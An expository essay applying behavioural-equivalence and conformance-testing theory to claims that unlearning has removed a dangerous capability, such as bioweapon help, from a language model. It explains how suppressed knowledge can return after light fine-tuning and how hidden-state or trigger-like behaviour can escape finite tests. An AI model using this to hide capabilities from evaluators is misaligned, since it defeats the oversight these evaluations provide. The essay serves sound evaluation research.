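# When behavioural equivalence licenses the claim that a model capability is gone

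## What does it mean to say that a model capability is gone?

Two systems are behaviourally equivalent when an observer who sees only what they do cannot tell them apart. Computer scientists developed this idea to decide when one program or communicating process can replace another, and they found that the answer depends on what the observer may do and where the system will be used. The idea also applies to large language models, whose developers sometimes want to say that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Their usual evidence is that the model failed a set of tests, but even this evidence can be hard to get. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), multiple developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would give such help. A model that does fail every test may lack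 the capability, or it may have the capability but show it only in situations the tests do not cover.

### Models, tests and unlearning

A language model is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are numbers called weights, which determine how the network turns an input into an output. A training procedure sets the weights. It feeds the network a very large amount of text and, when the network predicts the text wrongly, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction.

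For any prompt (the text a user supplies), the network computes a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A separate procedure, called sampling, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Sampling usually involves chance, so one prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and a single failure is weak evidence that the model lacks a capability.

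Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It changes the weights and costs far less than the original training. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published.

Many applications wrap a model in a scaffold, a program that calls the model one or more times and acts on its output. A scaffold can connect the model to tools such as a web browser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an external calculator that improves a model's performance in mathematics. Prompts, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning procedures are all contexts in which somebody uses a model, and some of them change the model.

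In a black-box evaluation, evaluators see only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box evaluation also lets them read the model's weights or activations (the numbers the network computes while producing an answer).

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge or abilities, ideally without affecting anything else. One simple method reverses training on the unwanted material, so that the model predicts it less well, while training normally on other material to protect the rest. Developers can also filter out the unwanted material before training starts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied this approach. Unlike a filtered model, an unlearned model once learned the material and may retain some of it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that unlearning techniques have obscured hazardous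 knowledge instead of removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken state-of-the-art methods. This kind of change is called suppression, because the model stops showing the capability but its weights keep what makes it quick to restore.

### What counts as a capability

A model's usual behaviour is a poor guide to what it can do. With the same weights, a model that refuses a request may comply when the request is reworded, and one that fails a problem may solve it when the prompt asks it to show its working. A capability is therefore something a model can be brought to do under stated conditions.

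Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, turn this thought into a definition. They start from an old analysis of human ability, on which a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. In their version, a model is able to do X if there are some background conditions (a prompt wording, a sampling procedure, a scaffold) under which, across many queries, it reliably succeeds at X when its output is best explained by its being directed at X. They use "trying" as shorthand for the output being best explained in this way, and the term implies nothing about a mind.

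They also give a behavioural test for whether an output is an attempt at the task. Suppose the prompt is "What is 23 + 34?" and the model prints 57. If the model is attempting to add, its output should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. A model instructed to print 57 whatever the question would also print 57 for 24 + 34, so its correct answer to the original question is no evidence that it can add. The evaluator discards outputs that are not attempts and counts successes among the rest.

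On this account, a refusal does not show inability, since a model that refuses is not trying. A perfect filter on harmful outputs does not show it either, because the filter makes the combined system unable to do the harmful thing without removing the model's own ability.

Harding and Sharadin raise an objection to their own account. If training against hate speech worked so well that no prompt would lead the model to attempt any, most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Yet the conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Chisholm and Lehrer raised the same problem for the conditional analysis of human ability in the 1960s, since someone may be unable to do something because she is unable to try. Harding and Sharadin doubt that the conditional has a definite truth value when "trying" means so little. They point to a repair, which adds the requirement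 that the model would do X by trying some action that is practically available to it, roughly one to which it gives an appreciable probability.

With the repair, the perfectly trained model counts as unable. That verdict may be premature for a safety evaluation, because it takes into account prompts, sampling and scaffolds but not fine-tuning. Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they accept that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. They suggest using the amount of computation needed to measure how hard the capability is to elicit (to bring out by deliberate effort).

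A measure of that sort seems better than a sharp line. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws a sharp line by calling a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. That puts a model that needs ten training examples in the same class as one that needs a million. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) instead defines capability by the targets a system can reach within given limits on work. An evaluator has to use the same definition for every model in a comparison. *Position* (2025) points out that one theory of capability reports average performance while another estimates mastery of a set of skills, and that their scores are not directly comparable.

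### Three claims in the same words

A developer who says that a capability is gone may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the model did not show the capability in the tests (*not shown*). This is only as informative as the testing was thorough. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that unless evaluators state how they tried to elicit a capability, a claim about it "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain agentic tasks.

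The developer may instead mean that the capability is *out of reach*: nobody can get the model to show it within a stated limit on effort, such as a week of expert prompt-writing plus fine-tuning on a thousand examples. Nobody can make every possible attempt within that limit, so the claim always covers more attempts than have been recorded.

The developer may instead mean that the model is no closer to having the capability than a model that never learned it (*no head start*). This claim is comparative, so it can hold even if both models could learn the capability in an afternoon.

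Two pocket calculators illustrate the difference. Both add correctly, and both have a multiply key that does nothing. Calculator A contains a table with the product of every two digits, but someone has cut the wire between the table and the key. Calculator B never had a table. Multiplication is *not shown* by either calculator, and any sequence of key presses produces the same display on both.

Suppose a technician opens both calculators and can reconnect the wire in ten minutes or install a new table in two hours. After ten minutes, calculator A answers 6 × 7 with 42, while calculator B, with the same wire in place, still does nothing. Calculator A had a head start that no key press could reveal. Whether multiplication was *out of reach* depends on how much time the technician is allowed. With five minutes, it is out of reach for both calculators. With one hour, it is out of reach only for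 B, and with three hours, for neither, even though B is the standard for a calculator that never held a table. So a model can have a head start even when the capability is hard to restore within a small budget, and a model with no head start can be easy to teach.

An operator can also get products without opening the calculator if she has a printed table of the products of digits. To multiply 23 by 34, she looks up 6, 8, 9 and 12, writes them as 600, 80, 90 and 12, and adds them on the calculator to get 782. This works equally well with A and B. *From Grind to Grasp* calls such help *assistance*, meaning a change in the task input that reduces the work needed while the state of the system stays fixed. The printed table is assistance, but the table inside calculator A is not, because it is part of the system's state.

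Networks have no single wire to cut, but some come close to calculator A. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, is closer still because it also used arithmetic. They trained one model on all four operations and another, the "oracle", with English text in place of the multiplication and division problems. They then trained the first model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both kinds of problem until the two agreed almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned both on multiplication and division, the imitator learned much faster than the oracle. A network that started from random weights and imitated the same oracle relearned about as slowly as the oracle itself, so the first imitator's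 head start came from its old weights and not from the outputs it had copied. This imitator is a slightly less perfect double than calculator A, because its agreement with the oracle covered two bodies of data and not every possible prompt.

### One form for the three claims

Let M be the tested model and R the reference model, the one that serves as the standard of absence. Write C[M] for M placed in a context C. If C is a prompt, C[M] is the model answering that prompt; if C is a fine-tuning procedure, C[M] is the model that results. Each of the three claims then has the form:

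> For every context C in a class K, an observer O cannot tell C[M] from C[R].

They differ in what fills the three places.

| Claim | Contexts K | Observer O | Reference model R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Not shown* | the prompts and scaffolds that the evaluators ran | a grader who marks answers right or wrong | any system that fails these tests |
| *Out of reach* | every context within the stated effort, fine-tuning included | the same grader | an imagined system that fails in all these contexts |
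| *No head start* | prompts, tools and procedures that change the weights | a grader who also records how much training each model needed | a model that never learned the capability |

The imagined system in the middle row is a bookkeeping device. If K contained a prompt that spelled out the answer, any model that can copy text would pass, so the claim that the capability is gone would be false of all such models. Anyone making the claim therefore has to specify how much help K allows.

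A larger K makes a stronger claim, and a single context in which O detects a difference refutes it. In the calculator example, adding a soldering iron to K was enough to refute the claim. How large K should be depends on who will have what kind of access to the model. A developer who publishes the weights has to include every fine-tuning procedure that a downloader could afford, while one who keeps them on its own servers may be able to defend a smaller K. When K contains every context that can be written in some programming language, the claim becomes one of contextual equivalence, the standard theorists use to judge whether one program can replace another.

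A claim of equivalence is also stronger when O is sharper. An observer who opens the case sees the table in calculator A without pressing a key. With language models, though, there is a limit to how sharp O can be, because sampling makes even one model's outputs vary between runs. O therefore has to compare frequencies and tolerate small gaps. This tolerance means that a model can match one reference model without matching another, even if O can't tell the two reference models apart. Suppose O misses any gap of up to two percentage points. If M scores two points above R, and R scores two points above another reference model R′, O can't tell M from R or R from R′. But M and R′ are four points apart, so O can tell them apart.

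Changing R changes the claim, and there is no general rule about which version is stronger. If we replace calculator B with one that cannot add either, A fails the comparison at 2 + 2, though nothing about multiplication has changed. The same problem arises when R differs from M in size or in unrelated training data, unless O is limited to the capability in question. Unlearning researchers therefore often choose R to be a model retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. The requirement that M match this model is called retrain equivalence.

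A model that matches R perfectly can still be unsafe. Calculator B has no table, yet anyone can get 42 out of it by adding 7 six times. Similarly, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) notes that a retrained model may still answer some forgotten examples correctly because it generalises from the remaining data. If R can do the dangerous thing, so can a model that matches it. Even if R cannot do it, R may learn to quickly with further training. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) asks whether a released model can acquire a designated capability from clean future data that does not overlap with the earlier data, a question that a perfect match with R leaves open.

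A model can fail the comparison with R without being dangerous. If a model prints nonsense whenever a prompt names a virus, it is easy to tell apart from R, which never read about viruses and says something sensible but vague. The model therefore fails the comparison, but it gives an attacker less help than R would as long as it keeps printing nonsense.

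## Which notion of equivalence does each kind of behavioural test check?

Whether an observer can tell two systems apart depends on what the observer can see and do. Concurrency theory, the study of interacting processes in computer science, defines equivalences for many kinds of observer. Likewise, what a tester can see and do when evaluating a language model determines the strongest equivalence the evaluation could establish, even with unlimited time. How much a finite number of tests can establish is a separate question.

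### Transition systems and traces

A labelled transition system consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a set of transitions, each of which leads from one state to another and is labelled with an action. The notation P –a→ P′ means that the system in state P can perform the action a and then be in state P′. A state may have several transitions, even several with the same action, and the definition doesn't specify how the system picks among them. Theorists call this nondeterminism. A process is a state together with everything that can follow from it.

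Short formulas describe small processes. The process 0 does nothing, a.P performs the action a and continues as P, and P + Q can behave as P or as Q. A final 0 is usually omitted, so a.b performs a, then b, then stops.

Let a stand for taking a coin, b for serving tea and c for serving coffee. The vending machine a.(b + c) takes a coin and then lets the customer choose either drink. The machine a.b + a.c also takes a coin, but that same step fixes which of the two drinks it can serve, and the customer cannot see which.

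A trace is a finite sequence of actions that a process can perform from its starting state. Two processes are trace equivalent if they have the same set of traces. Both vending machines have the empty trace, a, ab and ac, so they are trace equivalent. Someone who reads only the logs of past sales cannot tell them apart, however many logs she reads. But a customer who wants coffee may notice the difference, because a.b + a.c sometimes takes her coin and then offers only tea.

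### Tests that interact with the process

*Testing Equivalences for Processes* (De Nicola and Hennessy, 1984) defines a test as a process with one extra action, ω, that reports success. The test runs alongside the process under examination. A visible action happens only when both take part, but either can take internal steps on its own. A process *may* pass a test if at least one such run reaches a state where the test can report success, and it *must* pass if every run does. A run that gets stuck or goes on forever without reaching such a state counts as a failure.

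The test "insert a coin, ask for coffee, report success" succeeds on every run of the machine a.(b + c), so that machine must pass it. On a.b + a.c, one run succeeds and another gets stuck after the coin, so that machine may pass the test, but it isn't true that it must. Two processes are may-equivalent if they may pass the same tests, and must-equivalent if they must pass the same tests. De Nicola and Hennessy's testing equivalence requires both.

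May testing gives no more information than the logs. A successful run uses some trace of the process, and any other process with that trace could have taken part in the same run. Conversely, a test that follows a given trace and then reports success tests for exactly that trace. *Operational methods in semantics* (Amadio, 2025) states the theorem that a process Q may pass every test that a process P may pass exactly when Q has all of P's traces.

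Must testing corresponds to failures, which record more than traces do. A *failure* of a process P is a pair (σ, X), where σ is a trace and X is a set of actions, such that P can perform σ and reach a state where it can perform no action in X. The pair (a, {c}) is a failure of a.b + a.c, which can take the coin (a) and then be unable to serve coffee (c), but it is not a failure of a.(b + c). Two processes are failures equivalent if they have the same failures. Van Glabbeek's *The Linear Time* reports that this relation coincides with De Nicola and Hennessy's testing equivalence for processes that have no internal steps and only finitely many options in each state.

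In this theory, a process refuses an action if it cannot perform that action when its environment offers it. A chat model's refusal is text that the model outputs, so under this definition it is an action rather than a refusal.

### Van Glabbeek's machines

Van Glabbeek compares these equivalences with many others by imagining the process inside a black box and varying the controls and displays on the outside. For processes with finitely many options in each state, he finds fifteen equivalences, which he calls the linear time – branching time spectrum. Trace equivalence is the coarsest, meaning it treats the most processes as the same. Bisimilarity is the finest that any version of the box can test.

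The simplest box has a display that shows the name of the current action. If the last name stays on the display after the process has stopped, the observer cannot tell a finished process from a slow one and learns only the traces. If the display goes blank when nothing more can happen, she also learns where the process can stop. This separates a.b from a.b + a, since only a.b + a can stop after a. It does not separate the two vending machines, which both stop only after serving a drink.

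Next, van Glabbeek adds a switch for each action that lets the observer block or free it. The process still follows its own path but can start only free actions. Suppose the observer frees only c after the coin has gone in. If the display goes blank, the process has stalled, and she records the failure (a, {c}). The experiment then ends. A box with these switches therefore tests failures equivalence. Other versions test finer equivalences by letting the observer free more actions after a stall and continue, or by adding lamps that show which actions the process is ready to perform.

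Even with all these controls, no observer can distinguish a.(b.c + b.d) from a.b.c + a.b.d. Each process performs a, then can perform only b, then either only c or only d. The choice between c and d occurs at b in the first process and at a in the second. A single run can show the same actions, stalls and lamps in both cases, so the two processes have the same failures.

One run cannot always establish that a process has two abilities. *Process Behaviour* (Cerone and Hennessy, 2010) shows that no may test captures the property "can do a and can do b". If a process can do either action and then stops, a single run contains at most one of them, and a process that can do only that action could have produced the same run. To tell the two processes apart, the tester needs a second run from the same state.

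Van Glabbeek therefore gives the observer a replicator, which makes as many copies as she likes of the process in its present state. (An undo button that returns the process to its previous state has much the same effect.) The observer lets the process perform a, saves it, and runs several copies. If the process was a.(b.c + b.d), some copies can continue with b and c and others with b and d. If it was a.b.c + a.b.d, the copies of one saved state all end with c or all end with d, so seeing both c and d after a single save rules this process out.

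The replicator corresponds to simulation equivalence. A relation between states is a *simulation* if, whenever it relates P to Q and P –a→ P′, there is a Q′ such that Q –a→ Q′ and the relation also holds between P′ and Q′. Q simulates P if some simulation relates P to Q, which means that Q can match every step of P and go on doing so. Two processes are simulation equivalent if each simulates the other. The process a.(b.c + b.d) simulates a.b.c + a.b.d, but the reverse fails because, after a, either b.c or b.d would have to simulate b.c + b.d, and neither can match both of its options.

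An observer that can copy a process with a replicator but cannot detect a stall misses the dead end in a.b + a, because a.b and a.b + a simulate each other. An observer that can both copy processes and detect stalls tests a finer relation, ready simulation equivalence.

### Bisimilarity and the control of chance

A *bisimulation* is a relation that is a simulation in both directions. Whenever it relates P to Q, each can match every step of the other so that the states they reach are also related. Two processes are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. Bisimilarity requires the same relation to work in both directions, while simulation equivalence allows a separate relation for each. A challenger testing for bisimilarity may therefore switch from one process to the other partway through.

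Another of van Glabbeek's examples shows what the switch adds. The processes a.(b.c + b) and a.b.c + a.(b.c + b) simulate each other, even for an observer who sees stalls, but they are not bisimilar. After a, the second can reach the state b.c, where c is possible after every b. The first can only reach b.c + b, where one way of performing b leads to a dead end. To detect this difference, the observer must establish that *no* copy of the saved state would get stuck after b, but copies of b.c + b might also all happen to avoid the dead end.

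The tester therefore needs some guarantee that she has seen every branch. In what Abramsky (1987) called global testing, she runs copies of the process in every possible operating environment, so that together the copies follow every branch. Robin Milner had earlier pictured the environment as the weather, which determines which transition the process takes. He assumed that the weather has only finitely many states and that the tester controls it. By van Glabbeek's account, Larsen and Skou (1991) used probability instead. If each transition has a definite probability, a tester who repeats an experiment often enough can be as confident as she likes that she has seen every transition.

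Bloom, Istrail and Meyer objected that global testing is unrealistic. They also pointed out that a tester who could do it would learn more than bisimilarity requires. Milner's tester could discover which weather leads to which transition, and Larsen and Skou's tester could estimate how probable each transition is.

The charge of unrealism seems weak for language models. The weather corresponds to the random seed, a number that fixes the outcome of every random draw, and whoever runs the model can usually set it. With an open-weight model, the tester can read the probabilities without sampling. The other half of the objection holds, because such a tester compares the probabilities of outputs rather than only which outputs are possible.

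The table shows how the main observers fare with the two worked pairs.

| What the observer can do | Equivalence | a.(b + c) and a.b + a.c | a.(b.c + b.d) and a.b.c + a.b.d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read logs | trace | same | same |
| Block actions and see stalls | failures | different | same |
| Copy the state, without seeing stalls | simulation | different | different |
| Copy the state, see stalls and cover every branch | bisimilarity | different | different |

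### Why probabilities matter for language models

Unless a setting cuts off unlikely tokens, ordinary sampling gives every token a probability above zero, so every sequence of tokens is a possible output, including a correct answer to any question that has one. Any two models with the same vocabulary are therefore trace equivalent, whatever they have learned. May and must testing are of little use here too, because nearly every model can pass nearly every test but is guaranteed to pass almost none.

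The remedy is to let a test return a probability of success. According to *Characterising Testing Preorders for Finite Probabilistic Processes* (Deng, van Glabbeek and colleagues), Wang and Larsen extended may and must testing in 1992 to processes that combine probabilistic and nondeterministic choice. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools over many steps, has both kinds of choice. The sampler's choices have known probabilities, but what a user will type and which tool will reply first do not.

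Such a test has a set of possible results, one for each way of settling the nondeterministic choices. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.9 if its search tool replies before its database, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. May testing compares the best results, which for this agent is 0.9, while must testing compares the worst, which is 0.2. The best result seems the right one to use for a dangerous capability, since an attacker can arrange the favourable case. Someone who wants to rely on the agent needs the worst result.

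Must testing also fails any system that could run forever without succeeding. An agent that keeps retrying a task, where each attempt may or may not work, fails because one possible run is an endless series of failed attempts. In *A unifying approach to probabilistic testing equivalences*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead use *fair testing*, which requires that success remain possible from every state the run can reach. The retrying agent passes this test, but an agent that can reach a state from which success is impossible fails it. If each attempt succeeds with the same positive probability, an endless run of failures has probability zero, so it is sensible to pass the retrying agent. Chen and colleagues prove that their probabilistic fair equivalence is strictly finer than their probabilistic may equivalence.

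### What common evaluations check

The equivalences and observers in the next table come from these theorists' work on programs and communicating processes, which did not cover language models. The match between these equivalences and evaluation practice is an inference from what each kind of evaluation lets the tester see and do.

| Evaluation practice | What the tester does | Closest notion |
| --- | --- | --- |
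| Benchmark with one transcript per prompt | reads the log of one run | traces |
| Repeated sampling of a prompt | restarts from the beginning and counts successes | probabilistic testing |
| "The model must always refuse" | looks for a single bad run | may testing, with success meaning harm |
| Branching from a saved conversation | copies a state and continues each copy | simulation, or bisimilarity if the copies cover every branch |

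A benchmark transcript is one trace from a set that may be enormous. A correct answer proves that the model may pass, and a wrong answer proves that it can fail but not that it always will. A fixed list of questions is also weaker than the tests De Nicola and Hennessy define, which can react to what the process does. A red-teamer (someone who attacks a model to find its weaknesses) comes closer to such a test when she chooses each message based on the last reply.

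Repeated sampling brings in probabilities, and the scoring rule determines what the test checks. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability 0.1. With ten independent samples, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, while the chance that all ten succeed is one in ten billion. An evaluator who accepts any success is asking something like a may question, and one who requires all ten to succeed is asking something like a must question, so they can report opposite results for the same model.

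Restarting from the prompt is still a weaker test than copying a run halfway through. If c and d are equally likely, a thousand fresh runs of either a.(b.c + b.d) or a.b.c + a.b.d should give about five hundred logs of abc and five hundred of abd, so even exact frequencies would not distinguish them.

The requirement that a model always refuse harmful requests belongs mostly with may testing, although it sounds like must testing. Van Glabbeek (2019), in *Reward Testing Equivalences for Processes*, distinguishes *safety properties* (something bad will never happen) from *liveness properties* (something good will eventually happen). A test for safety uses ω to mark that the bad thing has occurred. The process is safe if no run can reach ω, that is, if it is false that the process may pass. One harmful answer therefore refutes the requirement. If the user must actually receive a refusal, the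 requirement also includes a liveness property, which a model that returns nothing would fail even though it gives no harmful help.

Pure safety testing checks whether a bad outcome can occur and ignores how often it does. Van Glabbeek describes three machines, one that never makes coffee, one that may or may not make it, and one that always does. If coffee stands for a catastrophe, only the first is safe, and the other two are equivalent. Likewise, a model that gives harmful help once in ten thousand runs and one that gives it every time both break a rule against giving such help. That rule is stricter than a requirement that the model lack the capability. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a capability requires reliable success under some background conditions, so one lucky answer in ten thousand would break the rule without showing that the model has the capability.

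Neither may testing nor must testing can check every requirement on an agent. Suppose one agent can either stall forever before it does anything, or pay for an order and deliver it. A second agent can do all this and can also pay without delivering. The two agents have the same traces, so may testing cannot tell them apart. Must testing cannot either, because both agents can stall at the start and so fail every must test that does not report success from the start. Yet only the first agent meets the condition "if it pays, it delivers", which van Glabbeek calls a conditional liveness property.

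He fixes this by assigning each action a number, positive for a reward and negative for a cost, and comparing the totals over whole runs. If paying scores −1 and delivering scores +1, the first agent's total never ends below zero, but the second's can end at −1. This equivalence is strictly finer than both may and must equivalence. An evaluation that checks only whether an agent can finish a task, or whether it always does, can miss such a difference.

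Branching from a saved conversation gives the tester van Glabbeek's replicator, provided the saved file contains everything that the system's future behaviour depends on. By sampling many continuations from the same point, she can also estimate how likely each one is. Whether she learns more this way than from ordinary transcripts depends on the system.

### When the equivalences coincide

Here, a process is *deterministic* if a given sequence of actions can lead to only one state. Van Glabbeek credits David Park with observing that all the equivalences in the spectrum coincide for deterministic processes. Two deterministic processes with the same traces are therefore bisimilar.

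To prove this, let P and Q be deterministic processes with the same traces. If P can perform a, then a is a trace of both, so Q can perform it too. Because both processes are deterministic, each has exactly one state it can reach after a, say P′ and Q′. The traces of P′ are whatever can follow a in the traces of P, and the same holds for Q′ and Q, so P′ and Q′ also have the same traces. "Has the same traces as" is therefore a bisimulation.

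The vending machine a.b + a.c shows why determinism is needed. In its logs either b or c can follow a, but no single state it reaches by a allows both, so we can't infer the traces of P′ from those of P. Nor is it enough for only one of the two processes to be deterministic. Amadio gives the example of a.b and a.b + a, which have the same traces. The first is deterministic, but only the second can stop after a.

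A bare language model is deterministic in this sense, although its output is random. If the state is the transcript so far and the actions are tokens, then token t after transcript x always leads to the same next state, x followed by t. Only the choice of token is random. This assumes that the weights stay fixed, that the software computes the same scores each time it receives the same transcript, and that the system keeps no record other than the transcript.

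Park's theorem is about which steps are possible, which is too coarse for language models, but the same pairing of states works with probabilities. If two models give the same next-token distribution after every transcript, we can pair each transcript in one model with the same transcript in the other. Every token then has the same probability in both models and leads to another matching pair, so even an observer who compares probabilities and can save and copy states at will cannot distinguish the models.

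Conversely, the probabilities of whole outputs determine the next-token distributions. If an answer has probability 0.5 of beginning with "Paris" and 0.2 of beginning with "Paris is", then "is" follows "Paris" with probability 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. This division is impossible for transcripts that the model would never produce by itself, so the tester has to supply that text in the prompt. For a bare model, then, branching from a saved conversation may save effort, but a tester with enough ordinary prompts and samples could find everything it reveals.

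Agents with hidden memory are different, because replaying them from a saved state can reveal differences that their transcripts don't show. Suppose an assistant plays a guessing game in which it announces that it has thought of a fruit (a), confirms that it is ready (b), and reveals an apple (c) or a pear (d). One version picks the fruit at random and writes it in a private note when it makes the announcement, so it behaves as a.b.c + a.b.d. Another does both only when it confirms, so it behaves as a.(b.c + b.d). If apples and pears are equally likely, the two versions produce the same transcripts with the same frequencies. But if a tester saves the agent, including any note, between the announcement and the confirmation and replays it many times from there, the first version will always reveal the same fruit, while the second will reveal a mix of apples and pears.

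If she copies only the visible conversation into a fresh copy of the first version, the note is lost. The assistant may then draw again, and the first version will look like the second. The same could happen in a safety evaluation if something written to an agent's memory early in a conversation determines whether it later helps with a dangerous request, because replaying the visible text would not restore that memory.

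Transcripts alone cannot even show that such memory exists. Van Glabbeek shows that every process, including a nondeterministic one, has the same traces as some deterministic process. Both versions of the assistant have the same traces as a.b.(c + d), which is how a bare model would behave if it chose the fruit only when revealing it.

When the reference process is deterministic, though, the observer needs less power than full bisimilarity suggests. Van Glabbeek proves that a process is bisimilar to a deterministic one if the two have the same traces and, after each trace, can refuse the same single actions. The process a.b.(c + d) never refuses c after ab, whereas both assistants with a private note can, because the note may say "pear". An observer who can allow one action at a time and see when the process stalls would therefore detect the hidden choice without copying the process, but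 she could not tell from the stall whether the assistant had drawn the fruit at a or at b.

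## How much can a finite number of tests establish?

Each equivalence in the previous section compares two systems on every test of a given kind, but an evaluation runs only finitely many tests. In 1956 Edward Moore proved that no finite number of tests can identify a machine if the tester knows nothing else about it.

Moore's theorem is about machines with a finite number of states. Each input makes such a machine produce an output and move to a next state, both of which depend only on the input and the present state. According to Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, Moore showed that for any such machine S and any finite experiment on it, some other machines would have given the same results, although a further experiment could tell them apart from S.

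Vaandrager and Melse (2024) argue in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test has N inputs, another machine can use a counter to behave like S for the first N inputs and differently from then on. Suppose a button switches a lamp on and off, and a tester presses it a hundred times. A machine that counts the presses and keeps the lamp off from the 101st onwards gives the same results.

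Finite observations can set a lower bound on the number of states a machine has, but never an upper bound, as Fields points out. A tester who has seen a machine react in three different ways to the same input knows that it has at least three states, but nothing she observes can show that it has only three.

The counter trick needs an input longer than any the tester has tried. A language model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, so the model accepts only finitely many prompts. Trying them all is possible in principle but not in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens.

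### What a limit on the number of states makes possible

The tester can establish much more if she has a specification, which is a machine that behaves as the tested one should, and can assume that the tested machine has at most m states. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design*, independently showed how to construct a finite test suite that is complete under this assumption, meaning that any machine with at most m states that passes the suite matches the specification on every input sequence, however long.

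Their construction, the W-method, uses two sets of input sequences, or words. The first set, C, contains a word leading to each state of the specification. The second set, W, contains, for any two states that differ in behaviour, a word that produces different results from them. Let n be the number of states in the specification, and let k = m − n be the number of extra states the tested machine might have. Each test consists of a word from C, then at most k + 1 arbitrary inputs, then a word from W.

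*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The specification reads words over the letters a and b, and accepts a word if its next-to-last letter is a. The empty word, a, aa and ab each reach one of its four states, so these words make up C. For W, the empty word and a are enough. The empty word tests whether a state is accepting, which separates the states reached by aa and ab from the other two. Adding the letter a then separates the two states in each pair. For instance, the machine accepts aaa but not aba, so aa and ab reach different states.

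If the tested machine has no extra states, the method gives fourteen different tests: the empty word, a, b, aa, ab, ba, aaa, aab, aba, abb, aaaa, aaba, abaa and abba. A machine with at most four states that gives the right verdict on all of them gives the right verdict on every word.

Suppose the tested machine has a fifth state. Reading b in the starting state should leave the machine where it is, but in this faulty machine it leads to the extra state. From there, a leads to the same state as it does from the starting state, but b leads to the accepting state that ab normally reaches. The machine therefore wrongly accepts bb. It still passes all fourteen tests, because none of them makes it read b twice in a row from the starting state. The suite for one extra state has 29 words and catches the fault because it includes bb.

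For this specification, the method produces exactly 15 × 2ᵏ − 1 different words.

| Extra states allowed (k) | Tests |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 14 |
| 1 | 29 |
| 10 | 15,359 |
| 20 | 15,728,639 |
| 30 | 16,106,127,359 |

The method works because the tests made from C and W alone show that the tested machine has at least n different states. At most k others remain, so some word from C followed by at most k inputs reaches each state. Each transition out of a state takes one more input to test, and the words in W are then used to check where the transition led.

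The same reasoning explains the size of the suite. With p possible inputs, there are about pᵏ⁺¹ ways to fill the middle of a test. There are at most n words in C and about n in W, and each test may need a number of inputs proportional to n. Multiplying these factors gives a total length that grows as n³pᵏ⁺¹, which matches the worst case in *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016). The length is therefore polynomial in n, the number of states the tester knows about, but exponential in k, the number of additional states.

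No method can avoid the exponential growth in general, as Moore already knew from machines that work like combination locks. Take a specification with one state, which outputs "no" whenever either of two buttons is pressed. A faulty machine with twenty extra states can behave the same way except that it outputs "yes" at the end of one particular sequence of twenty presses. If one wrong press jams the lock for the rest of the test, each test can try only one combination, so a complete suite has to try all 2²⁰, which is more than a million.

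### Fault domains

A limit on the number of states defines a *fault domain*, the set of machines to which the tester assumes the tested one belongs. A test suite is complete for a fault domain if every machine in the domain that passes the suite is equivalent to the specification. The claims in the first section include no such assumption because they are about what has to be true, not how anyone could find out. To establish one of those claims with finitely many tests, an evaluator has to specify what kinds of system the tested model might be.

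Testing also rests on a more basic assumption, which Tretmans (1996) calls the *test hypothesis* in *Conformance testing with labelled transition systems*. Tretmans points out that an implementation is a physical thing, so a theorem can apply to it only if some formal model describes its behaviour. The tester assumes that such a model exists without knowing which one it is. This assumption is fairly harmless for a language model when the weights stay fixed and the software is reliable. It is less harmless for an agent whose behaviour depends on web pages that change between runs.

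Tretmans also calls a test suite *sound* if every correct implementation passes it, *exhaustive* if every incorrect one fails it, and *complete* if it is both. Complete suites are almost always infinite in practice, so testers settle for sound ones, which can detect faults but cannot rule them out. Most evaluations of dangerous capabilities are at best sound in this sense.

Vaandrager and Melse doubt that it is sensible to assume a limit on the number of states, even for ordinary software, because each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double that number. They propose a different fault domain, which contains the machines whose every state lies within k inputs of a state that the words in C reach. This allows many more extra states for the same k. For example, a model of the FreeBSD 10.2 TCP server, which manages internet connections, has 55 states and 13 inputs, and setting k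 to 2 allows machines with up to 9,309 states. Vaandrager and Melse prove that suites from the W-method and several related methods are complete for this larger domain too.

The proposal limits how far away hidden states can be instead of how many there can be. That seems a more natural assumption for accidental bugs, which are often one or two steps from normal use, but it is a poor one for hidden behaviour that depends on a long and specific prompt. The twenty-press lock, for example, is outside the domain for any small k.

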